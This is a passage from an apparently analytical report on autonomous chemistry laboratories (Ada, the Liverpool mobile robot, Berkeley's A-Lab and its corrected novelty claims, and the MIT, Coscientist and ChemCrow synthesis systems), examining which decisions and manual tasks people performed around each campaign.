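| Ending each campaign after 35 samples | Unknown | Not reported |
| Making stock solutions and cleaning slides | People, by hand | Stated |
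| Refilling the racks every seven samples | People | Inferred |
| Excluding one failed sample per campaign | The team | Stated |
| Inspecting the photographs after the runs | People, by hand | Stated |

Thirty-five samples make five full loads of seven, so the team may have chosen that number in advance to suit the racks rather than stopping when the results levelled off.

The failed samples are a small example of the problem with outliers that Snapp and Brown describe. In the first run, a spectrometer briefly lost power, and one film received a score of 2,600, about three and a half times the best genuine result. In the second run, the liquid missed the slide and the film scored zero. The team excluded both from its analysis but does not report whether the software used the false 2,600 to choose its remaining samples. Even if it did, the damage would have been slight, because the false reading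 happened to come from a film close to the real optimum.

### What people did by hand in Ada's later campaigns

Ada was later used on other materials. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review, lists palladium films in 2022 and 2023 and adhesives in 2023. In his 2022 University of British Columbia thesis, *A self-driving laboratory for optimizing thin-film materials*, MacLeod writes that the first campaigns needed no "ongoing human intervention", which does not rule out people refilling racks. He then covers the first palladium campaigns, but the fullest account of their manual work is in the accompanying article by MacLeod, Parlane and colleagues (2022), *A self-driving laboratory advances the Pareto front for material properties*.

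The task was to make a palladium film by heating a solution of palladium salt and fuel until the two react and leave metal behind. Higher temperatures generally produce a more conductive film, but many plastics can't be coated that way. The team therefore looked for the Pareto front, the full set of best compromises between conductivity and temperature, so nobody had to decide beforehand how much conductivity to give up for a lower temperature.

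People made these decisions before the software took over:

- They restricted the search to two fuels, because their own separate work had shown that both gave conducting films below 300 °C.
- They chose four variables, which were the blend of the two fuels, the ratio of fuel to palladium salt, the concentration of the solution and the heating temperature, from 180 to 280 °C.
- They picked eight opening recipes by hand, spread over most of the space.
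- They wrote the rules by which the software discarded odd readings within a film, and by which it recorded a conductivity of zero if no readings remained.

The manual labour resembled that of the first campaigns. People prepared the stock solutions and put them in vials where the robot could reach them. They also cleaned the slides and painted a ring on each to keep the liquid in place. Ada then ran four separate campaigns totalling 253 experiments, at about two an hour.

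One load of supplies now lasted 40 to 60 experiments, or 20 to 30 hours, compared with 2 hours and 20 minutes in the first campaigns. The robot could work through the night, and a campaign of about 63 experiments needed perhaps one or two refills. Unattended running time rose roughly tenfold, although the form of approval had not changed and each experiment took longer.

After the campaigns, people tested the findings by spraying three recipes from the Pareto front onto three slides each. Spraying can cover the large areas that industry would need, which Ada's method of depositing single drops cannot. The film made at 226 °C conducted about as well as films made by sputtering, an established vacuum process. The film made at 191 °C reached only about 1% of the conductivity of solid palladium, but earlier work with this technique had needed 250 °C. The improvement with temperature that Ada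 had found therefore also held for spraying.

The speed claims for the palladium work come from simulations. MacLeod and colleagues fitted a model to Ada's results and used it to compare search methods. With no experimental noise, Ada's algorithm needed fewer than 100 samples to beat 10,000 random ones. The advantage was smaller with realistic noise. The thesis gives a tenfold saving over a grid search, which tests points at regular intervals. Both figures compare ways of choosing samples within the same space, so neither measures how the choice of space affected speed.

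### The mobile robot's search for a better catalyst

In *A mobile robotic chemist* (2020), Burger, Maffettone and colleagues automated a different part of the work. They left the instruments where a chemist would use them and built a robot, an arm on a wheeled base, to carry samples between them. The robot navigates by laser to within a centimetre, then touches a cube fixed beside each instrument to work out its position to a fraction of a millimetre.

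The goal was to produce more hydrogen from water with P10, a polymer powder that acts as a photocatalyst. Light frees electrons in the powder, and the electrons turn water into hydrogen. The holes they leave behind have to react with something else, so chemists add a hole scavenger, which the reaction uses up.

The robot weighed out the powder, added liquids, and took the vials to machines that sealed them under nitrogen and shook them in an ultrasonic bath. It then placed them over lamps and loaded them into a gas chromatograph, which measured the hydrogen. It handled sixteen vials at a time, two of which always held the same control mixture to reveal any drift over the days of the experiment.

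According to the abstract of *A mobile robotic chemist*, the search had ten variables, and the robot carried out 688 experiments in eight days. That is 43 full batches. If the 688 include the controls, about 600 tested new mixtures. The best mixture produced about six times as much hydrogen as the starting one.

### The hypotheses built into the ten variables

People chose P10 before the search began, and they chose the scavenger after a preliminary screen. The robot tested a range of scavengers derived from biological sources and automatically repeated any test that produced more than a set amount of hydrogen. Most of the scavengers produced little or no hydrogen. The amino acid cysteine was promising, although triethanolamine, the usual petroleum-derived scavenger, worked better. The team built the search around cysteine.

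The other ingredients represented ideas about what might help:

- Three dyes (eosin Y, methylene blue and rhodamine B) might absorb light that P10 does not.
- Sodium hydroxide makes the water more alkaline, which could change how fast the scavenger reacts.
- A detergent and a water-soluble polymer could keep the powder spread through the water.
- Sodium disilicate, another alkaline salt, was also on the list.

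The best mixture contained P10, cysteine, sodium hydroxide and sodium disilicate. The dyes, the detergent and the polymer were absent, so several of the team's ideas were wrong or at least unhelpful in combination. The software could reject a human hypothesis by setting an ingredient to zero, but it could not add an ingredient the team had not chosen.

The sixfold gain also looks larger because it was measured against cysteine rather than triethanolamine, the usual scavenger. In separate tests, Burger and colleagues measured about 670 micromoles of hydrogen per gram of catalyst per hour for the cysteine control, and their results for triethanolamine come to about 2,090 in one test and 3,570 in another. The best mixture, at 6.3 times the control, would have made about 4,200, which is 1.2 to 2 times the triethanolamine results if the tests are comparable. The team had reason to prefer a scavenger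 that does not come from petroleum, but the sixfold gain overstates the improvement over the best known recipe.

As a check, researchers later remade the control and the winning mixture by hand and tested them under a lamp that imitates sunlight more closely. The winning mixture was 5.6 times better than the control, close to the robot's figure.

### Refilling, repairs and permission to resume

A human operator loaded empty vials and removed finished ones. The software tracked supplies and texted the operator when vials, liquids or powders ran low. The storage stations held 39 racks and the campaign needed 43 batches, so someone almost certainly reloaded the stations at least once during the eight days.

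Some repairs involved a decision. Cameras recorded every station around the clock, so after a failure the operator could review the footage remotely, judge the type of failure and whether it was safe to continue, and restart the system without being in the lab. If work could resume only after that judgement, the restart was an approval covering that one failure. It was also the only approval inside the loop that Burger and colleagues describe.

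*A mobile robotic chemist* does not list which failures occurred during the eight-day campaign. By July 2019, after months of improvements, the system had about one error per 200 samples. At that rate, the campaign's 688 samples would produce three or four errors. Lab Online's *Robot chemist discovers a new catalyst* reports that the robot worked for 172 of the 192 hours.

The gas chromatograph limited how fast the campaign could run. It took 232 minutes to analyse a batch, while weighing, filling and illuminating a batch took 184 minutes in total. The robot could prepare one batch while the chromatograph analysed another, but the campaign could still finish only one batch every 232 minutes. Analysing 43 batches would have taken 166 hours, nearly all of the robot's working time. The robot had spare capacity. In an earlier 50-day test period, it spent about a third of its time moving samples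 and the rest waiting, charging or stopped by an error.

### How the team estimated the comparison with a human researcher

Times Higher Education's headline *Robot scientist ‘works 1,000 times faster’ than human researchers* comes from an estimate by Burger and colleagues of how long 1,000 experiments would take by three methods. Nobody ran 1,000 experiments by hand for the comparison. The last elapsed time in the table is based on the mobile robot's average of 6.2 batches a day.

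| Method | Experiments per day | Researcher's time | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 2 | 500 days | 700 days |
| Earlier semi-automated robot | 100 | 5 days | 12 days |
| Mobile robot | About 100 | Half a day | About 10 days |

Dividing 500 days by half a day gives the factor of 1,000. Burger and colleagues give a range of 500 to 1,000 and say clearly that it refers to the researcher's time. In elapsed time, the mobile robot was about 70 times as fast as working by hand and barely faster than their earlier robot. At the campaign's actual rate of 86 experiments a day, it would have needed almost the same 12 days.

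The half-day covers the set-up but not refilling vials, responding to text messages or restarting the system after errors. It also excludes the months spent making the robot reliable, although a laboratory that ran many campaigns could spread that time across them. However, Burger and colleagues note that their earlier robot needed a person to collect the results and work out the next batch. They did not include this work in the five days, so the comparison somewhat understates the newer robot's advantage.

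That omitted step is the only human decision between batches in the estimate. The team said the software that replaced it was effectively instantaneous, but did not measure how long a person would have taken. The factor of 1,000 therefore reflects labour saved, mostly in preparing vials, and is not evidence of how much time approvals take.

### What approving the space in advance gave up

Neither system could have found an optimum outside its search space, because the algorithms scored only the combinations that people had allowed and the robots could use only the bottles that people had supplied. The same is true of any closed-loop campaign that stays within its set limits, however good the algorithm.

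Ada's software could not control a film's heating time and temperature separately. The hot air took 100 seconds to bring a slide to 165 °C, so for shorter times the heating time also determined how hot the film became. The best films were heated for 76 seconds or less and never reached 165 °C. The software could not have tested, for example, ten minutes at 100 °C. The solvent, spinning speed and proportion of softening additive were also fixed, although MacLeod and colleagues list solvents and additives among the things that strongly affect how well holes move.

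If the optimum lies at the edge of the search space, a better result may lie just beyond it. Ada's optimum lay well inside both limits, so widening either would probably not have helped. But its position doesn't show whether changing a variable that people had left out would have helped. For example, the best possible film made with one solvent could still be worse than an ordinary film made with another.

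Each ingredient that a cautious chemist adds in case it matters also makes the search harder. If each variable can take ten values, two variables give 100 combinations, four give 10,000 and ten give ten billion. The Liverpool robot could test only a tiny fraction of such a space in eight days, and it relied on the algorithm to find the promising part.

People can also redraw the search space as results come in. The Ada team did something like this between projects, when it made temperature a variable in the palladium work. The Liverpool team would have had time to do it within a single campaign. When Burger and colleagues repeated their search 100 times on a model fitted to the robot's data, the software needed an average of 161 experiments to get within 5% of the best result. The real robot would have completed that many in about two days. The team could not have known this on the second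 day, because the model depends on data from all eight days. But a chemist who had seen from the results by then that the dyes were not helping could have replaced them with new ingredients, and the robot would have had most of a week left to test them.

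## The Berkeley A-Lab: people chose the targets and re-examined the results

Ada and the Liverpool robot looked for the best mixture within limits that people had set. The A-Lab team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California instead chose 57 inorganic compounds that calculations predicted to be stable, and the software had to find a way to make each one. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, report that the laboratory ran 353 experiments in 17 days and made 36 of the 57 compounds.

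These are corrected figures. When the article first appeared in *Nature* in November 2023, the team claimed 41 compounds out of 58 and called them novel. Other chemists disputed both the count and the word "novel", and the journal published a correction on 19 January 2026. The critics objected mainly to the compounds on the list and to the conclusions that software and people drew from the measurements, rather than to the robots.

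### How 57 compounds got onto the list

The team started from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated properties of inorganic compounds. The database marks a compound as "theoretical" if it has no entry in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main catalogue of experimentally reported crystal structures. The team kept the theoretical compounds that calculations showed to be stable, or nearly stable, against breaking down into other compounds.

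People then ruled out compounds with fewer than three elements and any with radioactive, very rare or toxic elements. They left out sulfides because these are awkward to handle, and allowed oxides, phosphates and several similar families. They also removed every composition that appeared in a standard handbook or in a collection of recipes that software had extracted from more than 24,000 publications. This left 432 candidates.

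The A-Lab handles its samples in open air, so software next calculated which of the 432 compounds would react with oxygen, carbon dioxide or water vapour at 600 to 1,100 °C. The 146 that would not react went on to the last step, in which people selected by hand the 57 whose starting powders were readily available. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that a later version could automate this step by reading stock lists and suppliers' websites.

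### How the A-Lab made and identified a powder

Chemists usually make such compounds by mixing powders, called precursors, and heating them until they react. A poor choice of precursors can produce an intermediate compound that reacts no further.

The software proposed up to five initial recipes for each target, based on 33,343 published procedures. In Szymanski and colleagues' example, a magnesium nickel phosphate, the first recipe used the most common precursor for each element. For the second, a model identified a barium magnesium phosphate as the most similar published compound and used its precursors, replacing the barium ingredient with nickel oxide. Three more recipes came from less similar compounds.

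Another model predicted a temperature for each recipe. The team chose to average the five predictions and use one temperature per target, here 900 °C, so that all five samples could share a furnace. This was a compromise for speed, since the best temperature may differ between recipes.

Robots weighed the powders, mixed them with ethanol and ceramic balls for nine minutes, and poured the slurry into crucibles. A robot arm put up to eight crucibles in each of four furnaces, which held the chosen temperature for four hours. Other robots ground the cooled product and took it to an X-ray diffractometer for an eight-minute scan.

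A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, so a scan shows a series of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. A neural network compared the peaks with patterns simulated from known structures and from the predicted structure of the target. A second program then carried out Rietveld refinement, adjusting a model of the sample until its calculated pattern matched the measured one as closely as possible. The software counted a success if the refinement showed that more than half of the powder was the target.

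If no opening recipe succeeded, an active-learning program called ARROWS3 chose the next experiments. It assumes that solids mostly react two at a time, works out which pairs of powders led to the unwanted product, and looks for precursors that avoid those pairs. It prioritises routes whose last reaction has a lot of energy left to release, because reactions with little left tend to be slow. It does not use the general-purpose surrogate models of Bayesian optimisation.

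The synthesis of CaFe₂P₂O₉, a calcium iron phosphate, is an example. The first four recipes, heated to 1,100 °C, gave glassy samples with little of the target. ARROWS3 repeated them at 800 °C and found that all four formed the same two intermediates, which would release only 8 millielectronvolts per atom in turning into the target. It then tried two new combinations of starting materials. One behaved like the first four, but the other formed a different intermediate that would release 77 millielectronvolts per atom. Heating that combination to 1,000 °C produced a powder that was 75% target, and the software stopped. The team reported that this took thirteen experiments.

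The software also abandoned a target once every available route was known to fail, and it skipped recipes whose outcome it could infer from earlier reactions. People had set the 50% threshold, but within that rule the software decided when to stop work on each compound.

### What people did before, during and after the run

At least one autonomy scale puts the A-Lab at the top, yet its team describes people at work at every stage.

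| What people did | When | Kind of act |
|---|---|---|
| Set the screening limits and picked the 57 targets | Before the run | Decision, with one inferred approval when the campaign started |
| Loaded vials, grinding balls, crucibles and bottles of powder | Before the run | Physical assistance |
| Refilled or replaced powders | As needed, without stopping the laboratory | Physical assistance |
| Cleaned the holders for X-ray samples | Whenever clean ones ran out | Physical assistance |
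| Dealt with equipment failures | As they happened | Physical assistance, occasionally with a decision |
| Analysed X-ray patterns that the software had fitted poorly | Not reported | Manual step or after-the-fact checking |
| Approved single recipes or batches | Not reported | Would be a sign-off |
| Retried 11 failed targets by hand | After the run | Manual step |
| Refined the X-ray patterns again by hand | After the run | After-the-fact checking |

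Szymanski and colleagues do not report that anyone approved individual recipes or furnace loads. The control software accepted jobs from researchers as well as from the decision-making programs, so a person could have added or changed experiments during the 17 days, but the team does not report whether anyone did.

When equipment failed during a task, that task paused until someone intervened, while the other stations kept working. For most failures the person followed prepared steps, so the work was physical assistance, unlike at Liverpool, where the operator had to judge whether it was safe to continue. In rare cases the person at Berkeley had to decide what to do. For example, about 0.5% of samples were lost to broken crucibles, and someone had to remove them and record this in the software.

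The failure rate averaged about 3.9% over 2,455 samples and a year and a half. Mechanical faults, such as an arm failing to pick something up, made up 89% of the failures. The team does not give a figure for the 17-day campaign. If the average applies to whole samples, people dealt with about 14 failures during the campaign. If it applies separately to each of the five tasks the software tracked, the number is closer to 70, or about four a day.

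It is harder to tell when Szymanski and colleagues analysed the poorly fitted patterns, and that analysis matters more. ARROWS3 used the measured yields to choose its next recipe. If a person worked out some of those yields during the run, that person was doing part of the loop's work, and the software's later choices depended on it. If the analysis came afterwards, it was a check on the results. They say the refinement they did later by hand played no part in the A-Lab's decisions, but they do not say when they analysed the poor fits.

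Eleven targets had failed because their reactions were too slow. People retried six of them at higher temperatures and five by regrinding and reheating the product, which the A-Lab's software could not order. The retries succeeded for two targets, one from each group. Based on these two, the team argues that small changes to the laboratory would raise its success rate from 63% to 67%.

### How much the closed loop added

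Of the 36 compounds, 30 came from the initial recipes, which the software based on published work before it had any results. A laboratory with the same robots but no active learning would therefore have made 30 of the 57 targets.

The other six compounds came from ARROWS3, which succeeded on about a quarter of the 23 targets that the opening recipes had visibly failed to make. Those 23 exclude four targets that the software counted as successes at the time but that turned out to be inconclusive. ARROWS3 also improved the yield of three compounds that the opening recipes had already produced. This was a useful contribution, but most of the compounds came from the opening recipes.

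ARROWS3 also used a good share of the robots' time. The lab tried at most five opening recipes for each of 57 targets, or at most 285 in all, so at least 68 of the 353 experiments, about a fifth, were follow-ups. The team reports no comparison with follow-ups chosen by a chemist, so it isn't clear whether ARROWS3 did better than a person would have. The 11 targets that people retried by hand are a poor comparison because ARROWS3 had already failed on all of them.

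The split also affects where approvals could have caused delay. Since the opening recipes did not depend on any result, a chemist could have reviewed all of them before the robots started. Only the follow-ups would have needed approval during the campaign.

### Twenty-one samples a day

In April 2023, Berkeley Lab announced that the A-Lab could process 100 to 200 samples a day, which it said was 50 to 100 times as many as a person could. The lab's best-known campaign averaged 21 samples a day, about a tenth to a fifth of the announced rate. The announcement does not explain the comparison with a person, but the two ranges imply that one person handles about two samples a day. On that basis, the A-Lab worked about ten times as fast as a person during the campaign.

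Part of the gap may come from equipment, since Berkeley Lab listed eight furnaces and the published campaign used four. But the furnaces do not seem to have been the limit. With full loads, 353 samples would have needed 45 loads, or about 11 per furnace in 17 days. Heating a load to 900 °C and holding it there took about seven hours, plus cooling time. The furnaces must have spent many hours idle, partly empty or waiting for the software to receive earlier results. Szymanski and colleagues do not break down the time, so we can't tell how much of the waiting involved people.

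They prefer a different measure, the number of compounds made per day, which they put at more than two. That number depends on what counts as making a compound, which was the subject of the dispute.

### What the critics found in the X-ray patterns

In the original version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, the team wrote that it knew of no earlier synthesis reports for 52 of the 58 targets. Soon after publication, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticized the quality of the analysis on X. He told Chemistry World (2024) that the automated refinement was at a "completely novice human level". He then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others in a fuller study, which they posted as a preprint in January 2024 and published in March.

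The study, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, by Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), covers the 41 claimed compounds and the two that people made by hand. It divides them into 36 full successes and seven partial ones, in which less than half of the powder was the target. (These 36 are not the same as the 36 in the corrected article.) Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four errors in 35 of the 36:

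- In 18 cases the fitted model was too far from the measured pattern to support any conclusion.
- In eight, the team had fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted.
- In 24, the team had no evidence for the feature that was supposed to make the compound new.
- In three, the compound was already in the ICSD.

The most common error concerns the positions of atoms in a crystal. When a compound contains two similar metals, such as magnesium and nickel, each metal may have its own set of positions (an ordered structure), or the two may share positions at random (a disordered structure). The usual calculations require a definite atom in every position, so the Materials Project contains only ordered structures. Experimenters had often made the disordered version long before, but the database listed an ordered version as theoretical, so the A-Lab's team took it for an unknown compound.

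One target was an ordered compound of magnesium, titanium, nickel and oxygen. Chemists had already reported a compound with the same composition but with the magnesium and nickel disordered. The diffraction patterns of the two forms differ only slightly in the heights of their peaks, and Leeman and colleagues could fit the A-Lab's measurement adequately with the known compound and a little nickel oxide. Five other targets were close relatives of Naples yellow, a lead antimony pigment, and chemists had reported disordered forms of those five in the 1980s.

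In some cases the X-ray pattern contradicted the claim. A zinc nickel antimony oxide should have shown a very strong peak at 17.9° if its nickel and antimony were ordered. The measured pattern had no such peak and matched a disordered compound that chemists had described in 2003.

Leeman and colleagues accept that three of the compounds were made, a success rate of 5%, and consider none of them new. The A-Lab had failed to make one of the three, which people produced afterwards by reheating. By the critics' reading, the 17 days of automated work yielded two of the intended compounds, compared with the 41 the team had claimed.

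The critics had poor data because they had to reconstruct the X-ray patterns from published images, and they write that their own fits are not definitive. They refined only some of the samples and suggested plausible known compounds for most of the others. Their evidence is strong where an expected peak is missing, but where two structures give nearly the same pattern, it shows only that the team had not ruled out the known compound. The team still had the burden of proof because it was claiming a discovery.

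*Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (2026), a preprint about Microsoft's materials generator MatterGen, describes the same confusion as a persistent problem for tools that predict new compounds.

### What the team conceded

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project with Yan Zeng, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 with more data that he said confirmed the results. According to Chemistry World, he had no doubt a person could refine the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

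More than two years after publication, Szymanski and colleagues wrote in the *Author Correction* that they had meant the compounds were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed "novel" from the title. They also dropped one target they had mistakenly included in the software's training data, which reduced the list from 58 to 57. After refining the patterns again by hand, they confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes and judged four inconclusive, because known compounds could explain the same peaks. Reviewers assessed this new analysis. The other 17 targets remain failures.

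The corrected article also changes the definition of success, so that a sample now counts if it contains either the ordered or a partially disordered version of the target. The new definition avoids much of the critics' most common objection but doesn't answer it, because they don't accept that the two versions are the same material. Disorder can change a compound's magnetic and electrical properties, for example. The 36 compounds are reasonable evidence that the A-Lab can produce a requested composition with roughly the predicted structure, but much weaker evidence that it made the specific compounds in the database.

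With the correction, Szymanski and colleagues published a table of earlier reports on the same or closely related compounds. The table lists earlier reports for all but 13 of the 57 targets, whereas the team had originally believed that 52 of 58 had none. It also separates the failed targets from the rest, so the two groups can be compared.

| Earlier report of the same or a related compound | Targets | Made or inconclusive | Not made |
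|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 44 | 38 | 6 |
| None found | 13 | 4 | 9 |

The middle column includes the two compounds people made by hand and the four inconclusive ones. Even allowing for those, the A-Lab did far better on compounds close to ones chemists had already made. One reason may be that its recipes came from published work. Another is that some of the unreported compounds may be impossible to make, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

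### Whether an earlier human check would have helped

The main mistakes were in the list of targets and the interpretation of the results. Approving recipes one at a time would not have caught them, because the recipes were reasonable and a chemist would have had no reason to reject any.

A chemist checking the target list would probably have found most of the known compounds. The team's automatic filters missed, for example, a barium zirconium tin oxide that the database listed as Ba₂ZrSnO₆ and the ICSD listed as BaSn₀.₅Zr₀.₅O₃, the same composition with every subscript halved. At half an hour for each of the 57 targets, the check would have taken less than a working week. It would have finished before the robots started, so it would not have slowed the campaign itself.

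Even with that search, the Berkeley team could have kept the known compounds on the list, labelled them and used them as a positive control, as King's group did with Adam's six known hypotheses. King's group searched the literature before it published, whereas at Berkeley outsiders raised the problem first.

Checking the X-ray patterns during the run would have taken more time. At half an hour each, 21 patterns a day would take over ten hours. Leeman and colleagues warn that if people have to do the analysis, a robotic laboratory may be no faster than an ordinary one. But a person could have checked only the claimed successes. The team originally credited 130 recipes with producing their targets, about eight a day, so checking them would have taken about four hours a day. The check could also have waited until the end of the run without slowing the campaign, though this would have delayed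 the article by a few weeks.

Human review of the results is not enough by itself, however. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University who was not involved in either study, told Chemistry World that for now "a knowledgeable human is needed" to work out what the laboratory has made. People on the Berkeley team had already examined the patterns that the software fitted badly. Where they suspected disorder, they fitted a disordered structure and counted the sample as a success. Leeman and colleagues found that in most of these cases, chemists had already reported the disordered compound. The Berkeley team was checking whether the target could explain the pattern, but it also needed to check whether a known compound could explain it equally well.

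Examining the X-ray patterns could not have settled some of the doubts. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so it is hard to tell from a scan whether they are ordered. For one copper magnesium vanadium oxide, the peak that would have settled the question lies at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans began at 10°. An expert reading the results could only have marked such compounds as undecided. If someone had asked beforehand how the team would recognise each target, the team could have started the scan at a lower angle or planned a different measurement.

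Checking results during the run could also have kept the search going, because the software stopped work on a target as soon as its analysis indicated success. ARROWS3 therefore never looked for a better recipe in the four cases that the team now calls inconclusive, or where the opening recipes gave a disordered compound instead of the ordered one. Leeman and colleagues write that the ordered versions might still be possible by other routes. If a chemist had rejected those results during the run, the software would have gone back to look for such routes while the powders were still in the machine.

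## Synthesis planned one recipe at a time: the MIT flow platform, Coscientist and ChemCrow

A chemist reviewing the A-Lab's recipes one by one would have found little to correct. Software that plans solution chemistry, which is used to make most medicines, leaves people more to do, because a plan can look right but lack details that a robot needs. Three teams dealt with this in different ways. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), chemists completed each recipe by hand. At Carnegie Mellon University, a program called Coscientist used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to write the robot's code. ChemCrow, built by a group in Switzerland and the United States, also used GPT-4 but had to ask its user before a robot could start.

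Each team made a few compounds from individual recipes, and none reports software that used the result of one synthesis to choose the next. The three systems therefore fall outside the closed-loop campaigns, but they show in detail what people do to a single recipe. King classes Coscientist and ChemCrow as language-model agents, not self-driving laboratories.

The teams state everything in this table except where it reads "not reported".

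| Step | MIT flow platform | Coscientist | ChemCrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactants and conditions | Software, with changes by chemists | GPT-4, from reagents that people supplied | GPT-4 and IBM's planning software |
| Amounts | Chemists | GPT-4 | IBM's software, with corrections by GPT-4 |
| Robot instructions | Chemists, with a script | GPT-4 | IBM's software, with corrections by GPT-4 |
| Permission to start | Operator, by pressing a button | Not reported | User, for each synthesis |
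| Manual work | Preparing and loading solutions | Moving plates, analysing samples | Not reported |
| Compounds made by robot | 15 | 2 | 4 |

### How the MIT software planned a route

*A robotic platform for flow synthesis of organic compounds informed by AI planning* (Coley, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) describes software called ASKCOS that plans a synthesis backwards. It starts from the molecule a chemist wants and applies rules about known reactions to split it into simpler ones, repeating this until it reaches chemicals that sell for less than $100 a gram.

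The team extracted 163,723 such rules from 12.5 million published reactions. One neural network picks the rules most likely to suit a given molecule. A second network, trained on 15 million published reactions and 115 million artificial examples of failed reactions, discards the least plausible suggestions. Other models propose solvents, catalysts and temperatures, and predict what the reaction would produce. If the predicted product differs from the intended one, the chemist has reason to doubt the route.

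These plans suited reactions in a flask, because that is how chemists had run most of the published ones. The MIT robot uses flow chemistry, in which pumps push solutions through heated tubes and the chemicals react on the way. A flow recipe needs a residence time, which is how long the liquid spends in the reactor:

residence time = reactor volume ÷ flow rate

A recipe for a flask doesn't include flow rates, so somebody had to work them out. For example, a 3-millilitre reactor must be fed at 0.1 millilitres a minute to give a residence time of 30 minutes.

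### What the chemists added and changed

Chemists had to supply at least the residence times and the proportions and concentrations of the ingredients. The software could not learn these from past work because no reaction database listed concentrations, proportions or the order of addition. It also could not predict solubility to within a factor of two, and undissolved solid can clog a narrow tube. The team therefore tested concentrations and approximate residence times by hand before a recipe went to the robot.

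The chemists also overruled some of the software's choices:

- For aspirin, the software's first choice was to heat the two ingredients together without a solvent. The chemists dissolved one of them first, to reduce the risk of a blockage.
- For secnidazole, an antibiotic, the software proposed 47 °C. The chemists used 140 °C and replaced the base with one that chemists commonly use in flow.
- For warfarin, a blood thinner, the software suggested a catalyst that cost more than $500 a gram, and the chemists chose one that was easier to obtain.
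- For quinapril, a blood-pressure drug, the chemists avoided two recommended reagents because of their toxicity.

Some of these changes made the chemistry faster. The team ran the warfarin reaction hotter than recommended so that it would need less time in the tube, but this made the product less pure. Warfarin molecules come in two mirror-image forms, and the product contained about four parts of the wanted form to one of the other. So a person decided, while writing the recipe, how much purity to give up for speed.

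In another case, the team dropped the software's plan for synthesizing bezafibrate, a cholesterol drug, altogether after the chemists reviewed and tested it and judged it a poor candidate for flow.

### What pressing "start" covered

The chemists entered the details of the synthesis in a spreadsheet, and a script expanded it into a chemical recipe file. The file listed which reactors and separators the robot should connect, in what order, where each solution was, and how fast each pump should run. Operators then prepared the solutions, loaded them in the specified places, opened the file and pressed a start button. A robot arm assembled the equipment, connected the tubes, and took everything apart after the run.

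Pressing the button was a sign-off, since nothing ran without it. But the chemists had already made most of the judgments when they tested the chemistry and wrote the file. The button press alone doesn't show that people, as well as the software, had written part of the plan.

The team lists seven recipe files for 15 compounds, so some files covered more than one. In one 28-hour run, the platform made celecoxib, an anti-inflammatory drug, and three close relatives by switching between bottles, so one press of the button probably covered all four.

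People may have made two other decisions after a run started. The team inspected the equipment for leaks while harmless rinse solutions ran through it, but does not report whether someone had to finish the inspection before the run could continue. A run ended either after the time set in the file or once a sample of the product looked good enough. Coley and colleagues do not report which runs ended early or who decided.

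The platform made all 15 compounds, with yields from 32% to 95%. Chemists already knew how to make them all, but the team had prevented the software from simply retrieving a published recipe. The software did not use the yields to improve its later plans. The team writes that automatic optimisation would be straightforward to add for reactions of one or two steps and harder for longer ones, because changing an early step affects all the later ones.

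### How Coscientist turned a request into robot code

Coscientist left much less for people to complete. In *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 four commands, which let it search the web, run calculations, look up equipment manuals and run an experiment. A user typed a request in plain English, and the model issued commands until it had code for the robot.

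GPT-4 needed the manuals because it had no information about equipment released after its training. The team split the manual of a liquid-handling robot into sections and turned each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the model sent a query, the software converted it the same way and returned the sections with the closest numbers.

The main test involved Suzuki and Sonogashira reactions, which use palladium to join carbon atoms and are common in making medicines. Coscientist had to design both reactions and run them on the robot, using a heater-shaker newer than GPT-4's training data. It looked up the reactions, picked the ingredients, calculated the volumes and wrote the code. The first version used the wrong name for a heater command. Coscientist consulted the manual and corrected the code, which then ran.

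The feedback Coscientist received here came from a software error. The chemical result arrived only after the experiment ended, and Coscientist did not use it to plan another one.

### What people did in the cross-coupling experiments

Boiko and colleagues write that they moved the plates by hand but that "no human decision-making was involved". That is plausible from the request to the finished experiment, but people had made several decisions before the request.

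According to Chemistry World, the request specified where each reagent was on the plate. The plate held four aryl halides, an alkyne and a boronic acid to join to them (one for each reaction), two palladium catalysts, two bases and a solvent. After matching the right partner to each reaction, the model still had to choose among 16 combinations of halide, catalyst and base (4 × 2 × 2) and set the quantities and conditions. The team reports that it never made the basic mistake of picking the boronic acid for the Sonogashira reaction. These choices did test its chemical knowledge, but people had already narrowed the options to a plate of suitable reagents.

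People also did work that the journal article mentions only briefly or not at all. In *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models*, an earlier version of the article, Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes (2023) thank other research groups at their university for some of the chemicals and for access to the instrument that analysed the products. In the list of contributions, they write that Boiko "assisted and oversaw" the experiments. In *Meet 'Coscientist,' your AI lab partner*, an article for the US National Science Foundation, Stoughton writes that Boiko analysed the samples himself.

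The contribution list doesn't show whether overseeing the experiments included approving them. Boiko may have read the code before the robot ran it, or stood by to stop the robot. The team does not report whether anyone had to approve either version of the code before it ran, so the approval status is "not reported". The person who carried the plates could presumably have refused to, but the team doesn't describe that as a check.

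The analysis found both expected products. The main article identifies them by their mass spectra and gives no yields, so it shows that the recipes worked but not how well.

### Where Coscientist needed more help

The claim about human decisions applies only to the cross-coupling test. In an earlier test, Coscientist had to work out which of three wells held red, yellow and blue liquid. It requested a measurement of the light each well absorbed and wrote code to interpret the numbers, but it solved the problem only after a person prompted it to think about how different colours absorb light.

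In another test, the team had Coscientist write instructions for Emerald Cloud Lab, a company that runs experiments remotely for customers. The code ran, and the laboratory's own software filled in most of the settings. The result showed that the instrument had injected an air bubble along with the sample, a standard caffeine solution. The team concluded that cloud laboratories need automatic quality checks. Approving the code beforehand would not have prevented the bubble, because the code did not cause it.

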